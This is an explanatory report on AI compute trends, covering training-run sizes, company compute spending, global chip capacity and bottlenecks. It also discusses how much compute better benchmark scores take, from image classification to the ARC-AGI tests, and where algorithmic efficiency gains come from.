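Other signs suggest that training runs stopped growing at the old rate. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, disappointed many people. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, according to the news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Each earlier GPT model had taken roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training, but OpenAI used less than it had for GPT-4.5. GPT-5 also matched Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the training compute, which would be about 10^26 FLOP.

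Part of the reason was a shortage of chips. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would have used around half of them for three months, leaving the other half for all experiments and users. To train with 100 times more compute every two years, OpenAI would have to increase its capacity tenfold each year, which Josh You considers unrealistic. Its capacity grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that pace, with the same share of chips going to each run, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years.

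Companies had also found a cheaper way to improve their models by moving compute into reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens the behaviour that led to good answers. For a time, this gave gains comparable to those of a larger pre-training run at a tiny fraction of the cost. But reinforcement learning runs grew quickly too, and Epoch AI's researchers thought that pace could not last much more than a year. Larger pre-training runs might then become attractive again. Josh You of Epoch AI did not expect a pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. The shift to reinforcement learning also makes the trend harder to measure, because an estimate that covers only pre-training misses a growing part of the total.

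The models of 2026 don't show a clear return to the old trend. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has stated that most of the Claude models it released that year used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, and that many used considerably less. Some of those models set new capability records. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 exceeded 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, so most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less training compute than a competitor's model from the year before. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic's statement still allows for a few larger runs, perhaps including its Mythos and Fable models.

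Companies now have enough hardware for a much larger training run. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second, so the site could perform 10^27 FLOP in about eight days at full speed, or in just under three weeks at 40%. Whether a company trains such a model now depends mostly on what else it could do with the chips. SpaceX, for example, rents out some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

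### How much compute do single companies use?

Companies' total spending on compute kept growing while the largest training runs did not. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending roughly triples each year.

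Anthropic's spending rose even faster within 2026. It totaled $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and $5.6 billion of that came in the second quarter, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). If both figures cover the same items, Anthropic spent about $3.3 billion in the first quarter, and its spending rose by about two thirds in the second. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, but they show no sign of a slowdown.

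Spending is an imperfect measure of compute, because the price of computing changes. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its capacity over time, in units of electrical power. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this into H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing capacity. OpenAI's total rose from 103,000 to 386,000 and then to 1.7 million H100 equivalents, about 17-fold in two years. Computing capacity roughly quadrupled each year while power tripled, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

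Epoch AI also estimated the capacity of four other developers at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

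The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies also use chips for cloud customers and other products, and outsiders can't easily tell how many go to the AI laboratories.

In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and R&D, which includes training. In 2024, R&D took the larger share, and Epoch AI estimates that most of that year's R&D compute went into experiments rather than final training runs. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. That was about 42% of its estimated $9.7 billion in total expenses, which also include staff.

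By a rough calculation, a final training run can take only a small share of a company's compute. OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2024 was about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP a day at full speed. GPT-5's training took about 10^26 FLOP, which is three days of that capacity, or ten days if the chips ran at 30% of full speed. A company can therefore multiply its total compute without training a larger model.

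Research and inference are also becoming harder to tell apart. OpenAI's researchers use AI agents to write code, and that use, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The compute these agents use counts as inference because they run on finished models, but the work they do is research. Most figures on how companies divide their compute come from outside estimates or the press. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that would help the public track AI development.

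### The world's AI chips

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. It grew about 6-fold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that the slowdown is not statistically significant. It could also be a lull between generations of chips, since Epoch AI points out that Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, in the latest quarter of the data.

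Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, shipped about 65% more of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 than in its second. The chips were also more powerful on average, so the total computing power shipped doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

Computing power can grow because buyers spend more or because they get more computing per dollar. Computing per dollar has improved by about 1.49-fold a year. Dividing the 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power by 1.49 gives 1.7, so spending on chips has risen by roughly 70% a year. This accounts for a little more than half of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

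The total capacity of all available chips, old and new, has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. If sales grew at a constant rate for long enough, total capacity would grow at the same rate. The 3.3-fold average is higher than the growth in sales mainly because it includes the surge of 2023. Over the most recent year, total capacity grew 2.6-fold, close to the growth in sales.

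| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |
| Computing power of all available chips | 3.3× | Since 2022 |
| Computing power of all available chips | 2.6× | Most recent year |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6× | Most recent year |

The last row comes from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. AI agents are models that carry out long tasks in many steps, and how many of them a chip can run depends on its arithmetic, its memory and its communication with other chips. Li (2026) therefore built an index that counts all three, in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*.

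Memory matters because a model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's parameters from memory. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, stored in 100 gigabytes, and a chip can read 3,000 gigabytes per second and perform 10^15 FLOP per second. Producing one token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP, or 0.2 milliseconds of arithmetic. Reading the parameters takes 33 milliseconds, so the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for memory.

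Serving many users at once reduces the waiting, because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them. But each user's text so far is also stored in memory, and the chip has to read each text separately. Agents build up very long texts as they work, so the chip has much more to read for each one. A new chip with the same arithmetic speed and twice the memory speed could run almost twice as many agents, although a count of FLOP would show no improvement.

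The world's computing capacity in FLOP grew 2.6-fold, and each unit of that capacity could do about 1.8 times as much work for agents as before. The 2.6 figure is the relevant one for how much compute deep learning uses. It is an upper limit on growth in use only if chips were equally busy in both years, since a sales figure doesn't show how much of the time they run.

### What could slow the growth?

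AI computing draws tens of gigawatts of electricity worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI's power use has tripled each year, and three more years at that rate would take it from 1.9 gigawatts to about 51. OpenAI's own plans imply slower growth. Epoch AI reports that the company expects to reach a low double-digit number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its power would grow 2.5-fold a year. Data centers of a gigawatt or more take about two years to build, so a company that wants one by the end of 2028 has to start now.

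In 2025, chip makers had enough processors, but shortages of fast memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins memory and processors into one unit) limited production, according to Epoch AI. Agents need fast memory most, so a shortage could hold back inference in particular.

Demand is unlikely to be the first limit on growth in total compute, because demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them (Sevilla, 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*). This does not establish whether cheaper AI causes that demand.

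Money could limit this growth, but opinions differ on how soon. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to use savings or raise outside money. However, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from a study of Anthropic that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

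Anthropic's accounts support both views. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned about two dollars in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute. In the third, it lost $23.3 billion on revenue of $17 billion. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) attributes the loss largely to computing costs, but the company would have lost more than $13 billion even if its compute had been free. A larger risk is that revenue could fall while most of Anthropic's spending obligations remained. The company has committed to years of spending, but its customers mostly pay for what they use, often without long-term contracts.

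The commitments also give a rough idea of planned growth. Anthropic expects about $448 billion to fall due before the end of 2030. That averages around $105 billion a year, or 2.6 times its current annual rate of nearly $40 billion. If spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach $160 billion a year by autumn 2027. The company's commitments so far are too small to sustain its recent growth rate, though it can still sign more contracts.

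Training data could limit the largest runs even if chips and money don't. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so if both grow at the same rate, each grows with the square root of compute. If compute rises fivefold a year, the data would have to grow about 2.2-fold a year, or 100-fold in less than six years, which is faster than people write new text. Companies are working on better synthetic data, which models generate for training. Reinforcement learning also depends less on existing text, because the model produces its own attempts.

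Training runs also cannot keep getting longer. While a company waits for a long run to finish, chips and methods improve, and a competitor who starts later with better ones can finish first. Epoch AI expects this could slow the growth of training compute after 2027. Without the factor of 1.7 from longer runs, growth would drop from fivefold to about 2.9-fold a year, unless developers made up the difference by using more chips or spreading a run across several data centers.

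## How much more compute does a better score take?

Without a better method, a developer can still raise a model's score by using more compute, but each further gain takes a larger increase than the last. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) tried to measure how much more is needed in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. Their main estimate is that halving an image classifier's error takes about 500 times as much compute. They concluded that continuing to improve models this way was quickly becoming unaffordable.

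### Why halving the error takes at least 16 times the compute

Thompson and colleagues treat performance as 1 divided by the error, so halving the error doubles the performance. Their theoretical argument runs as follows:

1. With n training examples, a model's typical error falls at best in proportion to 1/√n. Halving the error therefore takes at least four times as many examples.
2. Deep learning benefits from networks with more parameters than training examples. To keep that advantage, the number of parameters has to grow along with the data, so it also rises fourfold.
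3. Training compute is proportional to parameters times examples, so it rises by a factor of 4 × 4 = 16.

In general, the data needed grow with the square of performance, and compute grows with the square of the data, so compute grows at least with the fourth power of performance. This calculation is rough. Current language models don't fit the second step, because they have far fewer parameters than training tokens, though developers usually increase both together.

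A simulation in the same paper shows why people use deep learning despite this burden. The task is to predict a number from 1,000 inputs, of which only 10 matter. If those 10 are known in advance, a model that uses only them needs 15 examples to reach a certain accuracy. A model that uses all 1,000 needs 1,500 examples, or 175 if training penalizes it for relying on many inputs, which is roughly how neural networks avoid fitting noise. The penalty greatly reduces the data needed but reduces the compute much less, since the model still has to process every input.

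If an expert correctly picks 9 of the 10 inputs that matter, the expert's model does well at first, with little data and compute. But it stops improving once it has learned all it can from those nine inputs, and with enough data the flexible model overtakes it. Deep learning, like the flexible model, uses extra compute so that no one has to know beforehand which inputs matter.

### What 1,058 papers showed

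To see how compute and performance were related in practice, Thompson and colleagues went through 1,058 papers on image classification, object detection, question answering, translation and named-entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations in text). Many papers gave no details of their compute. For 51 ImageNet models, the team could obtain or estimate the number of operations in a single pass through the network, and they fitted

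log₁₀(error) = constant − 0.11 × log₁₀(compute per pass).

A tenfold increase in compute therefore reduces the error by about 22%. Equivalently, compute grows with performance to the power of 1/0.11, or about 9. Halving the error takes 2^9 = 512 times the compute, compared with the theoretical minimum of 16. The 95% interval for the power runs from 7 to 13.9, so halving the error could take from 128 to about 15,000 times the compute. Fitting the line to the best models at each level of compute, instead of the average ones, raised the power to 11.

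Compute explained 43% of the variation in ImageNet performance. Adding the year of publication as a stand-in for better algorithms explained another 12% and left the estimated effect of compute unchanged. Three years of better algorithms were worth an estimated tenfold increase in compute, or about 2.2-fold a year. That is between the rate Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition and the rate Erdil and Besiroglu found. Thompson and colleagues warned that such progress might do more to reduce the compute needed to match old scores than to improve the best ones, and that finding better algorithms may itself take more compute.

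The ninth power is based only on the compute in one pass through the network. Training compute also depends on how many images the network is trained on and how many times it processes each one.

The team's other measure, hardware burden, is closer to training compute. It multiplies the number of processors by their speed and the length of the training run. For ImageNet it gives a power of about 14, though that estimate is based on only 13 models. The power is 7.7 for question answering and around 50 for object detection, named-entity recognition and English-to-French translation.

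Powers as high as 50 are very uncertain. The power is 1 divided by the fitted slope, which for object detection is 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01. A slope one standard error higher would give a power of 33, and one standard error lower would give 100. Errors in the compute figures can also flatten the fitted slope, which makes the power look higher than it is. Hardware burden is prone to such errors because it doesn't account for how busy the processors were.

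### How did the forecasts turn out?

Thompson and colleagues extended these trends to lower error rates on each test, using two formulas that fitted the data about equally well. One is a power law, in which each halving of the error multiplies the compute needed by the same factor. The other is an exponential formula, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to 1/error.

| Test | Error in 2020 | First target | Extra compute, power law | Extra compute, exponential |
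|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, image classification | 11.5% | 5% | 10^5× | 10^13× |
| COCO, object detection | 46.7% | 30% | 10^9× | 10^14× |
| SQuAD 1.1, question answering | 4.6% | 2% | 10^2× | 10^10× |
| CoNLL 2003, named entities | 6.5% | 2% | 10^30× | 10^69× |
| WMT 2014, English to French | 54.4% | 30% | 10^11× | 10^18× |

The factor of 100,000 for ImageNet comes from the hardware burden, since (11.5/5)^14 is a little over 10^5. The ninth power would give only about 1,800. Thompson and colleagues estimated that training a network to 5% error would cost $100 billion at 2020 prices, compared with about $1 million for the best network of the time. Reaching 1% error would have cost 10^20 dollars, roughly a million times the world's annual economic output. They gave these figures to show how much more efficient hardware and algorithms would have to become, and didn't expect anyone to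 use that much compute.

ImageNet's error kept falling after 2020, though more slowly than the target suggests. Google's CoCa model reached 9.0% in 2022. By the hardware-burden formula, going from 11.5% to 9.0% should have taken about 30 times as much compute. CoCa's main training run used 2,048 chips for about five days, while NoisyStudent, the best network in Thompson and colleagues' data, had used about 1,000 chips of an older generation for six days. If all the chips ran at peak speed, CoCa's run used only about four times as much compute. If better algorithms cut the compute needed tenfold every three years, two and a half years of progress would account for most of the difference. This compares only two models, but it suggests that better algorithms did help at the cutting edge.

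The forecast for object detection was much too pessimistic, because detection improved mainly for reasons the formula left out. In 2023, Co-DETR reduced the error on COCO to 34%, most of the way to the first target. With a power of 50, that should have taken about eight million times as much compute as in 2020. Even for the largest language models, compute was growing only about fivefold a year, or 125-fold in three years, so no detector can have used anything close to eight million times as much.

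By the time of the forecast, the best system scored 95.1 on SQuAD, above the human score of 91.2, so the benchmark had little left to measure and developers had less reason to pursue the last few points. Some of the other targets may be impossible to reach with any amount of compute. Translation scores compare a system's wording with a human translator's, and even another human translator may not get full marks. ImageNet contains some wrong labels, so a perfect classifier would be marked wrong on those images. A power law with no minimum error will still predict that a finite amount of compute, however large, can reach such a target.

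With 2020 algorithms and hardware, a slightly better image classifier would have cost an unaffordable hundred billion dollars, but that price was bound to fall. Over six years, algorithms improving tenfold every three years would cut the compute by a factor of 100, and hardware getting 1.43 times cheaper each year would cut the cost by another factor of 8.5. The 100,000-fold increase in cost would then shrink to about 120-fold, or $120 million, assuming the algorithmic gains apply in full to a new record. Anthropic now spends that much on compute in little more than a day.

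Thompson and colleagues were right that better results would keep taking more compute and that developers would need more efficient methods. But they also wrote that compute would soon limit a range of applications. They underestimated how much companies would pay for a model that can do many kinds of work, which earns far more than one that labels photographs.

### Paying for more thinking

With reasoning models, developers can also get a better score by letting the model reason for longer or attempt the same problem many times. In many tests the score rises by about the same number of points each time the number of tokens is multiplied by ten:

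score = a + b × log₁₀(tokens).

Epoch AI's data on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet follow this pattern on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. Making the model's reasoning about 30 times longer raised its score by roughly 28 percentage points, or about 19 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, another 19 points would require reasoning ten times as long.

A curve like this can arise because some problems are much harder than others. If a tenth of the problems in a test take up to 1,000 tokens, another tenth up to 10,000 and another up to 100,000, each tenfold increase in tokens lets the model solve another tenth. In that case, the extra tokens are wasted on the easy problems. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) compared two settings of OpenAI's o3 model and found that, on puzzles solved at both settings, the higher one used more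 tokens to get the same answers.

The straight line can't continue forever, since no score can exceed 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as reasoning time increases.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The nonprofit ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI, a series of tests made up of visual puzzles that a model should not have seen before. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. GPT-3 scored 0% on the first version in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024. An early version of o3 scored much higher that December, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes the result and what it cost.

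ARC Prize tested o3 on 100 puzzles it had kept off the public internet. With 6 attempts per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7% at about $27 per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 87.5% at $4,560 per puzzle. Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens in both cases, so nearly all of the 172-fold increase in compute came from making more attempts.

That increase raised the score by 11.8 points, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase, and roughly halved the errors, from 24.3% to 12.5%. In Thompson and colleagues' terms, this is a power of about 7.7, at the lower end of their interval for ImageNet. Two results are too few to establish a law, and this is inference compute instead of training compute, but the improvement was similarly small for the compute added. ARC Prize paid people about $5 per puzzle.

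The dollar figures are much less certain than the token counts. OpenAI had not set a price for o3 when ARC Prize tested it, so ARC Prize had to use other models' prices, and its estimate has since risen and fallen by a large factor for the same amount of compute. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded an original figure of $6,677 for 400 public puzzles in the cheaper setting, or about $17 each. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that the estimate for the expensive setting later rose from around $3,000 per puzzle to around $30,000. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, which gives the current estimate of $4,560.

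Nineteen months after the o3 test, a small Chinese model scored slightly higher than o3's expensive setting at a much lower cost. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* gives a score of 89.0% at $0.02 per puzzle. The cost fell about 228,000-fold from o3's expensive setting, or roughly 2,000-fold a year. It fell more than 1,300-fold from o3's cheaper setting, and the newer model scored 13 points higher.

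Much of this drop reflects how inefficient the starting point was. If the DeepSeek model uses 56,000 tokens per puzzle, as many as a single o3 attempt, it would need about 1,000 times fewer tokens than o3 did with 1,024 attempts. The remaining factor of about 220 would come from a lower price per token. Only part of that factor is a saving in compute, because chips and markups also changed and the o3-pro price was a stand-in.

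o3's cost was also never the least that the task required. By the time of the test, a large combination of low-compute programs from ARC Prize's public contest could already score 81% on another hidden set of puzzles. OpenAI had trained the early o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and later developers could train on them too. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model that used less compute, and the best complete result ARC Prize obtained with it was 53%.

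### New tests and a new starting price

As scores on the first test approached their limit, ARC Prize introduced harder ones. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the same format but combines more rules in each puzzle. The released version of o3 scored under 3% on it.

| Test | Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | Early o3, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $27 |
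| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | Early o3, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.0% | $0.02 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | April 2025 | Released o3, medium effort | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.4% | $0.04 |

The contest winner's result is ARC Prize's figure for a separate hidden set, so it isn't exactly comparable with the others. On ARC-AGI-2, scores rose as costs fell. For the DeepSeek model, though, a higher score still takes more reasoning. Going from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting added 5 points on the first test and 15 on the second, where more of the puzzles were still unsolved.

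In the 2026 contest, an entry could score highly with little hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard using four modest Nvidia L4 chips for twelve hours. It runs an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed by removing some of its parts and storing many of the remaining values in three bits each. Several agents write and test small programs for each puzzle, and another agent checks and revises their answers. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry scored 91.25% on the private puzzles. The hardware figures here don't include the compute used to train the underlying models.

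ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games whose rules and goals the model has to discover by playing. Scores fell almost to zero again. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, and the whole test cost about $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

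Astra cost less to run at maximum effort than at medium effort, the reverse of the usual pattern. It scored 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort and 38.6% for $48,090 at medium effort. More reasoning per move let the model finish games in fewer moves, which reduced the total number of tokens. The logarithmic pattern therefore holds best when a model answers a question once. In a long task, mistakes also use compute, so a model that makes fewer of them can score higher and cost less.

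Changing the software around the model made an even larger difference. ARC Prize's standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. With a second setup, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories, Astra scored 99.9% for about $19,000. OpenAI had already tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores with a similar change, described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize revised five of Astra's metrics after publishing them, according to Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026), so the exact launch-day figures may have changed.

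The compute used to reach the leading scores did not keep rising from one test to the next. At the o3-pro price, running the early o3 on 100 puzzles in its expensive setting cost $456,000, about 24 times as much as Astra's nearly perfect run on ARC-AGI-3. In the 2026 contest, Frieder's entry scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard using one chip for nine hours.

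## Do the savings come from better algorithms, better data or larger scale?

Part of the fall in compute per task may depend on the rise in total compute, because some methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. By one reconstruction, two such methods account for most of the efficiency gained in language models up to 2023. Experiments with small models suggest that better training data also accounts for a large share of the gains. If total compute stopped growing, the compute needed for a given task would probably keep falling, but more slowly.

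### What small experiments can explain

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues looked for the improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain implied by the 2024 trend for language models. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, and retrained the model. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all versions could reach.

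| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A newer optimizer (AdamW instead of plain gradient descent) | 1.67 |
| A newer way to represent word positions | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function, the rule that sets each unit's output | 1.17 |
| A newer learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

Multiplying these gains overstates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues also built an early-style transformer by replacing four modern components at once. The separate gains implied a 3.55-fold difference in compute, but the measured difference was 1.33-fold. For the full change from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the predicted difference was 21.7-fold and the measured difference was 7.9-fold. The components of a design probably work best together, so an old component reduces efficiency more in a modern model than it did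 in its original design.

Some improvements were too hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers. These were a factor of 3 for better data, 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. Multiplied by the measured 7.9, they give a gain of about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

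### Why the transformer's advantage grows

To explain the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and fitted a scaling law to the best results for each design:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α).

Here C is training compute, A is a fitted constant, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The exponent α is 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer improves faster as compute grows.

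The transformer's gain over the LSTM grows with scale. Setting the two losses equal shows that a transformer needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72, to match an LSTM trained with compute C. The gain is the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's, so it is proportional to C^0.28 and nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in C.

The advantage was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. Extending the curves to the compute levels of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the level of notable models in 2023, even an early-style transformer would have a 352-fold advantage. The early-style transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so the changes to transformers since 2017 helped about equally at every scale tested.

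The other change whose benefit depends on scale is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. The Kaplan scaling law of 2020 implied that most extra compute should go into model size. With a hundredfold larger budget, a developer following it would use about 29 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as much data. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that both should grow about tenfold. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, this correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The calculation assumes that developers followed the Kaplan rule before 2022, but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

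The improvements that help equally at all scales add a factor of 2.6, which gives a total of

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360,

allowing for rounding. Because the factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms, and the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. The reconstruction still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data, better tokenizers, many small improvements or errors in the extrapolation could account for the difference.

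Older commentary often gives different figures because it relies on the first version of the paper. According to *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, that version extended the curves to 2 × 10^23 FLOP and attributed 91% of the gain to the same two changes. The gains of 6.3 and 26 that Epoch AI read off the curves also come from the first version.

### The rate depends on the point of comparison

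When a method's advantage grows with scale, measured efficiency can rise every year even if nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer each year with steadily more compute. Its efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays constant relative to a dense transformer, which uses the whole network for each token. The LSTM comparison assumes a 100-fold advantage in the first year.

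| Year | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2 |
| 1 | 163 | 2 |
| 2 | 266 | 2 |
| 3 | 433 | 2 |

Both columns are correct, but the growth in the middle column saves no compute for a developer who already uses transformers, because nobody would have trained an LSTM of that size.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that the usual estimate, that the compute needed halves every eight months, mostly reflects this effect. It estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. A commenter doubted that the eight-month estimate has this flaw, because its data include many models trained after 2018 with different amounts of compute. In principle, a fit to such data could separate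 the effect of a model's date from that of its scale, though the commenter accepted that this is hard with these data.

Scale dependence cannot explain why the compute needed to reach a fixed score keeps falling. If a transformer needs 29 times less compute than an LSTM to reach some loss, it will still need 29 times less next year, however large other models become. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in 2024, started with a transformer and cut the compute needed to reach a fixed loss about 30-fold by using new methods that work in small models.

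### How reliable is the extrapolation?

Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with at most 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight older Nvidia chips. The estimate for 2023 extends the curves by more than four orders of magnitude in compute, so small errors in the exponents change it a great deal. If the gap between the two exponents is changed by 25% in either direction, while the loss at 10^16 FLOP stays as measured, the total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860. That range includes the older figure of 22,000, so the experiments cannot show that it was too high.

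The size of the gain varies more across these variations than the share from each source, and the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for most of the gain in all of them. But the LSTM curve could be wrong because few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap with transformers. Similarly, plain gradient descent long seemed much worse than newer optimizers for training transformers, until researchers found settings that nearly closed the gap.

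Other evidence suggests that the paper understates scale dependence. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts as a constant 2-fold gain. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two studies with higher estimates for mixture-of-experts. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute. If either is right, a third important improvement depends on scale.

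Small experiments can also miss benefits that appear only in large models. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes tests on a model with 165 million parameters. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs, saved no training compute at this size, although three other techniques together made training about 3.5 times as compute-efficient. Small models rarely run out of memory, so multi-query attention attracted little interest when it appeared in 2019, but it became important as models grew.

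The *Rosetta Stone* study could not settle the question with data from commercial models. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods raise capability equally at every level of compute. If better methods help more at higher levels, the saving grows with scale. Testing this requires comparing old and new methods at several very different amounts of compute, which the study left for future work.

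### How much comes from better data?

Better training data can reduce the compute needed for a task even if the model and training method stay the same. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives several reasons to think data matter more than algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, but their designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. Over the same period, developers replaced loosely selected web pages with filtered text, synthetic data and examples written by experts. OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions of dollars on data.

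Training data has improved partly by more closely matching what the tests measure. Qwen3, for example, has nearly the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Its training data includes large amounts of mathematics, code and question-answering text. Qwen3 also trained on much more text overall, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality.

In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment that tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe, including the design and training settings, and one public text collection. They trained models using combinations of these recipes and collections, with between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. The oldest combination was GPT-2's recipe with OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.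 The newest was OLMo 2's recipe with UltraFineWeb, whose creators had trained a classifier to pick out useful pages.

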